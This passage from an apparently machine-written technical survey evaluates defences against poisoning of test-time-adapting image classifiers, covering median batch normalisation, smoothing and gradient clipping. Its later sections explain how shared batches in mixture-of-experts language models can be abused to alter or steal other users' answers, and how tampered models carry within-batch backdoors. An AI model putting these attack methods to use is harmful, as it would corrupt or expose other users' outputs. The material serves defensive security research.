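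DIA shifts the batch statistics most in the last few BN layers. Wu and colleagues therefore tried using only training statistics in the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the network's 53 BN layers, while keeping τ = 0.6 in the rest. With eight such layers, the attack's success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by about a further 40 points for 20 malicious images. Increasing the number of these layers from 0 to 16 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

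Together, smoothing and the layer-wise rule lowered the attack success rate on ImageNet-C by about 50 points for the ordinary model and 40 for the adversarially trained one. If the layer-wise rule accounts for 40 of the ordinary model's 50 points, smoothing alone did little for that model. An attacker could also undo most of this reduction by sending more malicious images. With 40 of them, the success rate against the ordinary model fell by only about 20 points, even when 16 layers used training statistics, so roughly four in five attacks still succeeded.

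This is expected, given how the distortion spreads. Using training statistics in the last layers stops the attacker from adding new distortion there, but the victim's features have already passed through about 40 layers that still use batch statistics. An operator also has to choose τ and the number of protected layers. Wu and colleagues admit that this is hard without data from the new conditions, which an operator lacks.

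### Averaging over earlier batches

A layer can also smooth its statistics over time. It starts from the training statistics and updates a running average after each batch:

μ_t′ = α · μ_(t−1)′ + (1 − α) · μ_t

and likewise for the variance. Park and colleagues tested this with α = 0.8, so that the current batch has a weight of only 20%. Fixed smoothing can't go that far without hurting accuracy, because the other 80% would be training statistics. In the running average, most of the remaining weight soon belongs to recent test batches, which presumably share the current conditions. After ten batches, only about 11% of the weight is still on the training statistics.

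The table compares the running average with the combined defence of Wu and colleagues. The figures come from Park and colleagues, who tested at corruption severity 5 and let the attacker set pixels freely. They used 40 malicious images out of 200 on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C.

| Benchmark | Measure | TeBN | Smoothing and last layers | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Targeted success rate | 83.9% | 33.9% | 18.2% |
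| CIFAR-10-C | Benign error, no attack | 14.9% | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Benign error, indiscriminate attack | 31.0% | 28.0% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Targeted success rate | 91.8% | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Benign error, no attack | 40.1% | 41.7% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Benign error, indiscriminate attack | 59.8% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-C | Targeted success rate | 97.8% | 32.2% | 11.0% |
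| ImageNet-C | Benign error, no attack | 66.6% | 66.6% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Benign error, indiscriminate attack | 81.5% | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The running average does better than the fixed mixture against both kinds of attack, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, poisoned batches continue to affect its statistics on later batches. In the tests above, the model had adapted only to benign batches before each attack. When the attacker poisoned every batch from the start, the running average's benign error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 21.7% to 24.1%, while TeBN, which keeps no statistics from earlier batches, stayed at 31.0%. (These figures are averages of the results Park and colleagues report for the 15 corruptions. The averages they print for this repeated attack are 4 to 5 points higher than those results imply.) A running average would also lag behind a sudden change in conditions, such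 as when a car's camera enters a tunnel. These tests did not measure that lag because they used one corruption at a time.

Both defences work much better against targeted attacks than against indiscriminate ones. On CIFAR-10-C, the fixed mixture removed 50 of the 84 points of targeted success but only 3 of the 16 points of added error. Rifat and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran FCA against a TeBN model with smoothing. Without smoothing, the attack raised benign error from 20.0% to 38.9%. With 40%, 60% and 80% of the weight on the training statistics, benign error under attack was 37.7%, 36.2% and 34.2%. They don't report the unattacked error at each weight, so smoothing itself may account for some of the 34.2%.

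A likely reason is that a targeted attack has to raise one particular label above all the others, so it fails whenever the weakened push falls a little short. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any wrong label, and a weaker push is still enough for images whose top two labels have similar scores.

### Adversarially trained source models

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the source model with one trained on adversarial examples. These examples shift a network's batch statistics during training, so the researchers expected the model to learn to give the right answer despite the shift.

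Adversarial training gives partial protection. Against two adversarially trained ResNet-50s running TeBN on ImageNet-C, the success rate with eight malicious images was about 80 percentage points lower than against the ordinary ResNet-50. With 32, or 16% of the batch, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. On the CIFAR benchmarks, adversarial training lowered the success rate with 32 malicious images by about 60 points on CIFAR-10-C and 70 on CIFAR-100-C, but the attack again succeeded with larger numbers.

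Adaptation reduces the loss of accuracy on ordinary images for which adversarial training is usually criticised. Without adaptation, the robust ResNet-50s were about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C. With adaptation, they were about level on average and about 10 points ahead at severity 5. On CIFAR-10-C one robust model beat the ordinary one by about 5 points, but on CIFAR-100-C the robust models were worse.

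Adaptation even helped on clean images. The eight robust CIFAR models that Wu and colleagues downloaded classified 85% to 88% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 60% to 67% of the CIFAR-100 ones, compared with 95% and 79% for an ordinary network. Soft pseudo-labelling raised the robust models' accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. TeBN alone usually lowered accuracy, so the gain depends on parameter updates, and an operator who wants it must accept the risk that those updates are poisoned.

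Park and colleagues rule out adversarial training as a defence because operators of adapting models often have neither the training data nor the computing power to retrain. Wu and colleagues avoid retraining by downloading models that are already robust. Such models are easy to find for CIFAR and ImageNet, but may not exist for a specialised task.

### Median batch normalisation

Extreme values can drag the median, the middle value when all values are in order, much less far than the mean. People who design distributed training systems already use medians to combine results from many computers when some of them may be sending false ones. Park and colleagues apply the idea to BN in MedBN. For each channel, over all images and positions in the batch, the layer computes

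η = median of the values z

ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

and normalises with η and ρ in place of μ and σ. This requires no retraining, and an operator can add it to any adaptation method that uses batch statistics.

Park and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Take n numbers, of which an attacker controls m.

- The attacker can move the mean as far as they like, even with m = 1.
- If m is less than n/2, the median stays within a finite distance of both the median and the mean of the benign numbers, whatever the attacker does.

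If the attacker sets all m malicious numbers to the benign mean plus L, the overall mean moves by (m/n) · L, which grows without limit as L grows. The median's shift is bounded. Because the benign numbers are in the majority, they can't all lie above the median or all lie below it. The median therefore stays between the smallest and largest benign numbers, and the attacker can't move it further than the width of that range.

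The theorem covers only the centre, η. The spread, ρ, is still based on a mean of squared deviations, so a single malicious value can make it as large as the attacker likes. In the example with ten values of 10, the batch median is about 0.07, assuming the benign values follow a bell curve. But ρ² is 5.70 + (0.5 − 0.07)² ≈ 5.89, so ρ is about 2.43, slightly more than the ordinary σ. The victim's 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.07) / 2.43 ≈ 0.14, which keeps its sign but is only about a third of its proper size.

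The table extends the example to other malicious values.

| Malicious values in a batch of 200 | Mean | Median | 0.4 after ordinary BN | 0.4 after MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 values of 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 10 values of 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| 40 values of 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 40 values of 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| 40 values of 10 | 2.00 | 0.32 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

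The median's position depends on how many malicious values lie above it, not on their size. This helps greatly against extreme values but not against slightly unusual ones, and forty values of 1 move the median further than they move the mean. Under MedBN, a benign value of 0.3 would change sign in all three rows with forty malicious values.

Large malicious values also shrink every benign value towards zero under MedBN, which could still cause errors in general.

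### Taking the median of the spread as well

Park and colleagues also tried measuring the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of |z − η|. Targeted attacks succeeded even less often with MAD. On CIFAR-10-C, their success rate against TeBN was 2.9%, compared with 19.2% for MedBN and 83.9% for ordinary BN.

Even without an attack, however, the MAD version misclassified more images than MedBN: 18.4% against 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C, 46.1% against 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C, and 85.1% against 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Its error rate on ImageNet-C was higher than that of a model that does not adapt at all. The MAD version also had a higher total error than MedBN under indiscriminate attack on all three benchmarks, so it protected users mainly because it already misclassified many images without an attack.

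Part of the loss may come from a missing scale factor. For a normal distribution, the MAD is only about two thirds of the standard deviation, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.48. The formula that Park and colleagues give omits this factor, which would make the normalised values about one and a half times as large as the network learned to expect. They did not test a corrected version, and kept the mean of squared deviations in MedBN.

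### How well MedBN did in its own tests

The table gives the results for TeBN from Park and colleagues, with the same severity and numbers of malicious images as before.

| Benchmark | Targeted success, BN | Targeted success, MedBN | Error under indiscriminate attack, BN | Error under indiscriminate attack, MedBN | Error with no attack, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 22.3% | 15.2% |
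| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8% | 2.8% | 59.8% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8% | 0.4% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet-C, MedBN stopped both attacks almost completely. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the indiscriminate attack still raised error by 7 or 8 points, compared with 16 and 20 points under ordinary BN. The attacks were more effective when the attacker controlled a larger share of the batch, as the theorem would suggest. With 80 malicious images out of 200, targeted success on CIFAR-10-C rose to 38%, and the indiscriminate attack raised benign error to 34%.

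Poisoning every batch instead of a single one made little difference to MedBN. With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, switching from the isolated to the repeated indiscriminate attack raised the error from 20.3% to 20.8% under MedBN and from 28.1% to 31.4% under ordinary BN. Targeted success rates were nearly the same for the isolated and repeated attacks.

MedBN also worked for semantic segmentation, in which the model labelled every pixel of a street scene. Park and colleagues used batches of three images, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to change the label of one chosen pixel in another image, and succeeded 69% of the time under ordinary BN and never under MedBN.

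Without an attack, MedBN raised TeBN's error by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. The increase on ImageNet-C was larger for methods that also update parameters, from 61.1% to 68.4% for TENT and from 59.1% to 66.2% for ETA. Park and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for TeBN but not for these methods on ImageNet-C. TeBN with ordinary BN had an error of 66.6% there, so without an attack an operator would have done better to use it than TENT with MedBN.

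Defences should be tested against attackers who know about them, and Park and colleagues do this in an appendix. They added a term to the attacker's loss, |median of the malicious values − median of the benign values|, to bring the two medians closer together. The table shows the targeted success rate against TENT on CIFAR-10-C.

| Attack | Ordinary BN | MedBN |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the current parameters | 72.4% | 18.4% |
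| Attacker knows only the source model | 53.7% | 11.2% |
| Attacker knows the current parameters and matches the medians | 31.9% | 7.5% |

The attack that accounts for the defence is the weakest of the three, even against ordinary BN, so an attacker who knew about MedBN would not use it. Its extra term keeps the malicious values centred on the benign ones, which rules out the only way of moving the median. The term might help against a detector that compared medians, but the attack provides very little evidence of how MedBN would do against one designed to beat it.

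### The disagreement over MedBN

Rifat and colleagues changed the attack much more simply, by crafting FCA's images on a copy of the model with ordinary BN layers and then submitting them to a model that uses MedBN. In their usual setup on CIFAR-10-C, MedBN largely failed to prevent the rise in benign error for the five adaptation methods they tested. They conclude that MedBN makes malicious images harder to find without making the model much more robust.

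The difference arises because the median has zero derivative with respect to most values. In a channel with an 8 × 8 grid and a batch of 200 images, only one of the 12,800 values passes any gradient back through the median η. An attacker who optimises through MedBN therefore gets useful directions almost entirely from ρ, which mostly shrinks the values of every image in the batch. The attacker can't learn from these gradients that pushing many values across the middle at once would move the median. If the attacker optimises through a mean instead, every value gets a gradient, and raising the mean by raising many values will usually raise the median too. Security researchers call this gradient masking, where a defence blocks the gradient search for an attack without removing the weakness.

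In their main tests, Park and colleagues crafted the malicious images through MedBN itself, so gradient masking could have weakened the attack. They also found that malicious images stood out in the deeper layers of an ordinary BN network but blended in with benign ones under MedBN, and took this as a sign that MedBN neutralises them. However, the images would also blend in if masking had left the search without useful gradients.

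The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. In the original tests on CIFAR-10-C, an indiscriminate attack already added 7 points of error despite MedBN. A better attack unsurprisingly adds more, and neither the theorem nor the worked example rules this out. The striking claim for MedBN is that targeted attacks almost never succeed, and Rifat and colleagues didn't test them.

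Nguyen and Nguyen attacked MedBN with images crafted on ordinary BN, and MedBN lowered their success rate only slightly. But their attacker supplied half of each batch, while the theorem requires a malicious share below one half, and the victims' images carried a trigger. Their result shows that MedBN fails when the attacker supplies half the batch, but not whether it protects unmodified images when the attacker supplies 5% or 20%.

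The theorem doesn't settle that question. In the worked example, ten malicious images out of 200 can move the median of a channel by up to 0.07 benign standard deviations. Shifts this small can add up if they push the same way in thousands of channels, and only an experiment can show whether an attacker can line up that many under MedBN. An easy test would be to craft ordinary DIA images on the source model with its BN layers, submit them to the same model with MedBN, and count how often the victim gets the chosen label. Until someone reports the result, the success rates of 19.2%, 2.8% and 0.4% are best read as the least an attacker can achieve.

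## Defences that filter inputs, slow the update or separate users

Smoothing and MedBN change only how a BN layer computes its statistics. An operator can also choose which inputs the model learns from, limit how far each batch moves the parameters, or put unrelated users' inputs in separate batches.

### Dropping uncertain inputs

Many adaptation methods already discard some inputs to protect accuracy. Uncertain predictions are wrong more often, so a model that learns from them tends to reinforce its mistakes. EATA skips images whose prediction entropy exceeds a threshold. SoTTA, a method designed for noisy streams, skips images whose most probable class has a low probability. Both should catch attacks such as NHE, which rely on high-entropy images.

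Filters that discard images the model is uncertain about miss malicious images that it classifies confidently. Park and colleagues ran DIA on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images in each batch of 200, and most of these images had low entropy. After the filters of ETA and SoTTA were applied, malicious images still made up at least 15% of the remaining images, compared with 20% before. Rifat and colleagues found that FCA's malicious images also mostly had low entropy. Neither attack has to aim for confident predictions, because their losses depend only on other users' images and so don't push the model towards uncertainty about the malicious ones.

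EATA may even favor such images. It multiplies the loss of each image by e^(H₀ − H), where H is the image's entropy and H₀ is a constant, so an image with an entropy of 0.1 gets 2.2 times the weight of one with 0.9. (Extremely confident images still have little effect, because their entropy gradient is close to zero.)

ETA also computes its batch statistics from the whole batch before filtering, so a malicious image that the filter rejects has already distorted the normalisation of every image in the batch. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary BN, the targeted attack succeeded 75% of the time against ETA and 72% of the time against TENT, which has no filter.

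To extend the filter to the batch statistics, the operator would have to run the batch once to score the images and again with only the accepted ones. This would double the computation needed for prediction, and the attacker would already have distorted the pass that produced the scores. Malicious images that the model classifies confidently would still get through. Dropping uncertain benign images would also shift the averages towards easy images, which may not represent the conditions the model needs to adapt to.

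### Sharpness-aware updates

SAR and SoTTA combine their filters with a different kind of parameter update. An ordinary update moves the parameters θ against the gradient g of the loss. A sharpness-aware update first moves them a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest,

θ′ = θ + ρ · g / ‖g‖

then computes the gradient at θ′ and applies it to the original θ. This steers the model towards parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss, so that a few bad inputs should do less harm. The second gradient roughly doubles the cost. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, measured 340 milliseconds per batch of 64 for SAR and 174 for TENT.

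Sharpness-aware updates gave almost no protection against FCA, which works almost entirely through the batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised SoTTA's benign error from 20.3% to 38.4%, about as much as it raised TENT's. Rifat et al. and Park et al. both point out that the technique guards against inputs with large gradients, while their malicious images had small ones.

The same results provide little evidence about poisoning through the update. SAR did well against such poisoning in the tests by Su and colleagues, but it also filters its inputs, so those tests don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the sharpness-aware step.

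Park and colleagues found SoTTA much harder to attack than Rifat and colleagues did. The table shows their targeted success rates with ordinary BN layers.

| Method | Filter | Sharpness-aware update | Running average of batch statistics | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | No | No | No | 72% | 91% |
| SAR | Yes | Yes | No | 77% | 65% |
| SoTTA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% | 15% |
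| Running average alone | No | No | Yes | 18% | 11% |

Almost all of SoTTA's protection comes from its running average. Rifat and colleagues describe SoTTA as a filter plus a sharpness-aware update and don't mention the average. If their version normalised with the current batch alone, that would explain why it did no better than TENT.

### Slowing the update

Su and colleagues added four protections to plain entropy minimisation, one at a time, and tested them under their two attacks on CIFAR-10-C. Without an attack, TENT's error is 19.7%.

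| Protections in use | Error under BLE (low entropy) | Error under NHE (high entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and moving average | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The entropy threshold lets the model learn only from images with an entropy below 0.05 · ln 10, or about 0.12, which requires a confidence of roughly 98%. This prevents most of the damage from NHE but little of the damage from BLE, whose images the model misclassifies with high confidence.

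Augmentation brings the largest improvement against BLE. The service alters each image at random and trains the model to give the altered copies the same prediction as the original. A crafted perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so random alterations tend to weaken it.

With a moving average, the service keeps a second copy of the model and moves it only 0.1% of the way towards the updated model after each step. This slow copy makes the predictions and supervises the updates. At that rate it takes about 690 steps to cover half the distance to a changed model, so a short burst of malicious images barely affects it, but it is also slow to follow genuine changes in conditions.

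Random restoration resets each weight to its source value with a probability of 1% per step, so after 69 steps about half the weights have been reset at least once. On its own it removes much of the damage, but it adds nothing to the other three protections. Su and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that the other three already bring the error within half a point of TENT's error without an attack, which leaves little damage to repair, while restoration also erases useful adaptation.

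Su and colleagues added the protections one after another, so their table can't show how the protections rank. They call the moving average very effective, but it could remove at most a few points by the time they added it. They also don't report each row's error without an attack.

All of these protections act on the parameter update, and the experiment tested only attacks through that update, because the malicious images were in separate batches. An attacker who shares the victim's batch could still distort the normalisation, even if the weights did not change. The closest test of that case is Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger attack on CoTTA, a method that combines augmentation, averaging and restoration. CoTTA blocked most attempts, but it blocked fewer when the attacker also augmented the malicious images.

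### Predicting from several altered copies

Augmentation can also protect the prediction itself. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes SAFER, which makes four altered copies of each image, most often by blurring, filtering out fine detail or adding noise. It compares the network's features for the original and the copies, drops the version that agrees least with the others, and averages the predictions of the rest. The adaptation method then learns from this average.

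Koziak and Guo tested SAFER on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using malicious images crafted on a separate model. When every image was malicious, TENT's accuracy was 27.8%. SAFER raised it to 79.8%, and simple JPEG compression raised it to 75.8%. Without an attack, SAFER lowered TENT's accuracy by less than a point on PACS but by about 5 points on two parts of another benchmark, OfficeHome. SAFER's computation grows with the number of versions, and with four it needs about five times as much as TENT.

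These figures include the attacked images, so they mostly measure resistance to adversarial examples. When half the images were malicious, TENT's accuracy was 53.1%. If the benign half had stayed at 85.4%, TENT's accuracy without an attack, and the malicious half had scored 27.8%, the average would have been 56.6%. The difference is only 3.5 percentage points, which leaves little harm to other people's images for SAFER to prevent. Koziak and Guo also report that an attacker who optimises through the random alterations defeats the defence.

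### Limiting what one input can change

Li and colleagues limit the influence of each input directly. Their method computes a separate gradient gᵢ for every image and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C:

gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

The model then averages the shortened gradients. In a batch of n images, k malicious ones can contribute at most kC/n to the average, however extreme they are. Clipping only the batch's average gradient doesn't give this limit, because a single huge gradient can still determine the average's direction.

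Clipping improved accuracy even without an attack. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a vision transformer that adapted continuously, TENT classified 60.8% of images correctly. An entropy filter raised this to 63.1% and clipping raised it to 64.9%, while a sharpness-aware update left it almost unchanged at 60.7%. TENT took 174 milliseconds per batch, and clipping added about 15.

Li and colleagues designed the method to stop an adapted model from revealing the inputs it has seen. Adding random noise to the clipped gradients gives a formal guarantee, called differential privacy, that replacing any one input changes the probability of any outcome by only a limited amount. The guarantee also applies to poisoning, because a later photograph getting the label t is one such outcome. At their strictest setting, which lowered TENT's accuracy by 2.3 points, their bound implies that one malicious input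 can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most 1.8%.

The bound weakens quickly as the attacker sends more inputs. For 13 malicious images in a batch of 64, about 20%, the same calculation only limits the rise to 76%, and the bound weakens further if the attacker poisons more batches. A real attack might achieve far less, but Li and colleagues didn't test any. Their guarantee also excludes networks with BN, where one image affects the gradients of all the others, so they used networks with layer normalisation. These networks have no shared batch statistics to attack, which leaves the gradient update, and clipping limits how much each image can change it.

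*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) gives a certified guarantee for models that adapt to a small set of labelled examples. It holds against an attacker who knows everything and can change up to T of those examples in any way. The guarantee doesn't carry over to test-time adaptation, because there are no labels and the set of inputs constantly changes.

### Keeping users apart

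The protections above make an attack weaker or harder to carry out. An operator can prevent the attack by making each answer independent of strangers' inputs, and doesn't need an experiment to show that this works.

Methods such as MEMO, which adapt to one image at a time, prevent one user's images from affecting another's predictions if the service resets the model after each image and normalises with stored statistics or that image's own. The service also doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill, but accuracy is usually lower than with batched methods and each answer takes much more computation. With 32 altered copies per image, for example, the service would run 32 images forward and backward through the model for each answer, compared with one for TENT. An attacker who can alter the victim's own image can still use an ordinary adversarial example.

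A less drastic option is to fill each batch from a single account. The operator must then keep separate adapted parameters for every account, or poisoned updates will carry over from one to another. This takes only about 0.2 MB per account for a ResNet-50, because TENT changes about 53,000 of its parameters. Delay is a larger problem, since an account that sends one image a second would take over three minutes to fill a batch of 200. A batch of 16 fills in 16 seconds, but at that size a channel's mean varies by about 0.25 standard deviations from one batch to another, compared with 0.07 for batches of 200.

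Separate accounts protect customers from each other but not from the sources of their own images, such as a malicious seller on an online marketplace or a hijacked traffic camera. The damage stays within the affected customer's stream, and clean images that arrive later can repair some of it, as Cong and colleagues found for their attack.

An operator who wants to keep mixing customers' images in the same batch could cap each account's share of it. With a cap of 1%, or two images in a batch of 200, an attacker who needs ten images has to open five accounts. This helps only if accounts are expensive or hard to obtain.

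For decisions where an error would be serious, the operator can use a fixed model, which removes both routes and takes no extra computation. This gives up the accuracy gained from adapting, which for TENT on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity was 26.5 percentage points. Running both models and sending disagreements to a person would not work well there, because the models would disagree on at least 26.5% of images even without an attack.

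A better fixed model can reduce the accuracy lost by not adapting. In Li and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer without adaptation classified 55.0% of ImageNet-C images correctly at severity 5. In Su and colleagues' tests at the same severity, a ResNet-50 classified 18% correctly without adaptation and 47% with the best of four adaptation methods. The transformer is a larger network, but an operator who has the resources to run it would get more accuracy from leaving it fixed than from adapting the ResNet-50, and other users could not influence its answers.

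### Testing a defence fairly

None of the published tests of these defences covers everything that an operator would need to know. A fair test would include the following:

- An attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it. For defences with random alterations, the attacker should average the gradient over many of them. The test should also include images crafted on an undefended copy of the model, because a defence such as MedBN can block the attacker's gradients without removing the weakness.
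- Both routes. Some malicious images should share the victim's batch and others should arrive in earlier batches, with the model carrying its parameters forward as it would in service. A method that passes only the second test, like the protections in Su and colleagues' ablation, may still fail the first.
- Several shares of malicious inputs. A result at one share shows neither where a defence starts to fail nor how quickly.
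- Targeted and indiscriminate goals, since smoothing the batch statistics helped much more against the first than the second.
- Accuracy without an attack, for the same model and settings. Otherwise a defence can appear to limit the damage when it has merely made the model worse to begin with.
- Error rates for unaltered inputs only, because errors on the attacker's own images harm nobody else.

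## Shared batches in language models and federated systems

Image classifiers that adapt at test time mix their users' inputs on purpose. Language-model services also batch many people's requests, but only to keep their processors busy. An ordinary transformer with fixed parameters normalises each token separately, and nothing in its design lets one request affect another. Some variants of that design do let requests affect each other, as do systems that keep learning from their users.

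### Expert capacity

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a token (a word or part of one) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts, which a small component called the router picks. If h stands for the numbers that represent the token and W for the router's weights, the router scores the experts as

G(h) = softmax(h · W)

The layer then multiplies the output e(h) of each of the k highest-scoring experts by that expert's score and adds up the results. Mixtral, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token.

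So far no other user is involved. That changes if the operator limits how many tokens each expert may process. A batch of t tokens gives each of n experts tk/n tokens on average, and the limit is usually a multiple γ of that:

C = γ · tk / n

The limit stops a popular expert from delaying the others. When more than C tokens are routed to the same expert, the system drops the excess or sends it to another expert. Dropping a token usually does little harm, because the layer adds its output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. But whether a token reaches its original expert can depend on other people's requests.

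Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, turned this into an attack. The attacker's requests fill up an expert that the victim's tokens need, and the model computes the victim's answer without it. Mixtral as released doesn't limit how many tokens an expert can take, so it is immune. Hayes and colleagues added a limit of 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch. The average load would be 24 tokens per expert, so γ was about 1.6. The attacker supplied seven of the eight requests, chose their order, and changed the model's answer to one prompt.

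Hayes and colleagues call this a proof of concept in a toy setting, and testing one prompt does not show how often the attack would work. The attacker also controlled 87.5% of the batch, far more than DIA needs. Inputs in a batch share limited space in the experts, which start each batch empty. However, a language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a token that changes in one batch stays in the victim's answer and influences the rest of it.

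The same limit can leak information. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used a routing rule under which each expert keeps the tokens that score highest for it. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a single common English word, from changes in the attacker's own output. The attacker knew the model, controlled the order of the batch and could resubmit requests alongside the victim's as often as necessary. The model was only the first two layers of Mixtral, with a changed routing rule and rounded router weights.

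### Do current systems still limit experts?

He, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that existing models often run without any capacity limit once they are in use. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes how SGLang, an open-source serving system, spreads a busy expert's tokens over several identical copies on different processors. For each layer and batch, SGLang solves a small optimisation problem to decide how many tokens each copy receives. The copies' loads must add up to the expert's full load, so no token is lost. Since the copies have the same weights and each token still goes to the expert the router chose, the answer doesn't depend on which copy processes a token. vLLM, another open-source serving system, uses load balancing of the same general kind.

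An attacker can still slow such a system down. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, sent prompts that repeat a single token thousands of times. The router sends all the copies to the same few experts, and the processors that hold those experts become a bottleneck. With eight processors and batches made up entirely of attack prompts, the wait for the first token of an answer grew by 20% to 148% across 13 models. Such batches delay ordinary users only by making them queue. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the wait grew by 7% to 65%. The shared element is again a limited resource, processor time, but the attack delays answers without changing their content. The delay can also affect later requests, which have to wait for the batch to finish.

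The same bottleneck gives operators a reason to bring limits back. He and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which tokens to drop. The table shows average accuracy on eight language benchmarks, which was 64.0% without a limit.

| Tokens the expert drops | Limit of 2 times the average load | Limit of 1.5 times the average load |
|---|---|---|
| The last in the batch | 60.8% | 55.1% |
| Random ones | 61.3% | 59.1% |
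| Those with the lowest router scores | 64.0% | 63.1% |

With the tighter limit and the lowest-score rule, the expert layers of the model OLMoE ran 30% faster for a loss of 0.9 points. He and colleagues call this rule stable because shuffling the requests doesn't change which tokens it drops. That would stop an attack that depends on coming first in the batch. But a victim's token can still be dropped if other users' tokens score higher, so an attacker with higher-scoring tokens could push it out. Yona and colleagues exploited a rule of this kind. He and colleagues apply the limit on each processor separately, so the attacker's requests would have to land on the same processor as the victim's. He and colleagues didn't test an attack.

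Even without a limit, a user's answer can depend slightly on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can produce different outputs because the service batches it with a varying number of other requests. The batch size affects the order in which processors add numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a difference can change a word when two candidates are almost tied. An attacker could perhaps influence how full a batch is, but this is a very poor way to steer an answer because the batch affects the computation only through its size.

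### Tampered models and shared ranges

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much more powerful attacker, who can alter the model's design before the operator installs it. The attacker could, for example, convert a popular model to another file format and upload the altered version to a public collection. The altered model behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger. It then copies information between requests in the batch, so the attacker can read, replace or steer another user's answer.

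Reading and replacing answers always works once the trigger fires, because the model only moves memory from one place to another. Steering is less certain, but for each of three language models, Küchler and colleagues found a version of the backdoor that made the model refuse 100 out of 100 requests. Targeting a particular person is hard because the attacker usually can't choose whose request shares the batch. These attacks don't threaten an operator whose copy of the model is intact. The backdoor shares data directly between requests, and a trigger affects only the requests in its batch.

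Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that follows every operation in a model file to trace which users' inputs can influence which users' outputs. They ran it on 1,680 files from a public collection. It proved that 361 had no leaks between users for the input sizes tested, and it found leaks in 269 that nobody had tampered with.

Those leaks come from dynamic quantisation, which speeds up a model by rounding its internal numbers to 256 evenly spaced levels. The levels run from the smallest to the largest value in the whole batch. If everyone's values lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart. If one request then produces a value of 100, the levels are about 0.4 apart, and only seven of them are left for everyone else. A victim's values of 0.05 and 0.15 both become 0.

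This leak most closely resembles the attack on batch normalisation, since in both cases the samples share a statistic and the effect ends with the batch. A maximum is easier to distort than a mean because a single value sets it. Still, Küchler and colleagues think the leak may be hard to exploit, and they didn't try to change anyone's answer through it.

### One poisoned device among many

Federated learning trains one model across many devices without collecting their data. *FedPoisonTTP* examines a version in which the devices, called clients, also adapt to their own test inputs. In each round, a server sends the current parameters θ to some of the clients. Each one adapts them to its unlabelled images, with a method such as TENT, and returns the change Δθᵢ. The server combines the changes into

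θ ← θ + η · Σ wᵢ Δθᵢ

where wᵢ is client i's share of the images and η is a step size, and sends the result out in the next round.

The clients share parameters, not batches, so one client's images can't directly distort the normalisation of another's. Damage to the shared parameters, however, carries over into later rounds.

In *FedPoisonTTP*, the attacker controls a client and can alter its images, but sees only the model that the server sends out, not other clients' images or updates. The server decides which rounds the attacker joins. The attacker therefore predicts the next shared model by averaging the server's recent updates, subtracting their own estimated contribution, and adding the update they plan to send. They correct the prediction when the real model arrives. The predicted model plays the same role as the surrogate in the attack by Su and colleagues. *FedPoisonTTP* also takes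 from them its two main losses and the idea of keeping the features of malicious images ordinary.

The threat model describes a single malicious client, but the main experiments use five malicious clients out of ten. Each one alters half of its images, so a quarter of all images are malicious. The table gives the accuracy of the five benign clients at corruption severity 5, using the high-entropy loss. In the "attack, no sharing" condition, every client adapts alone.

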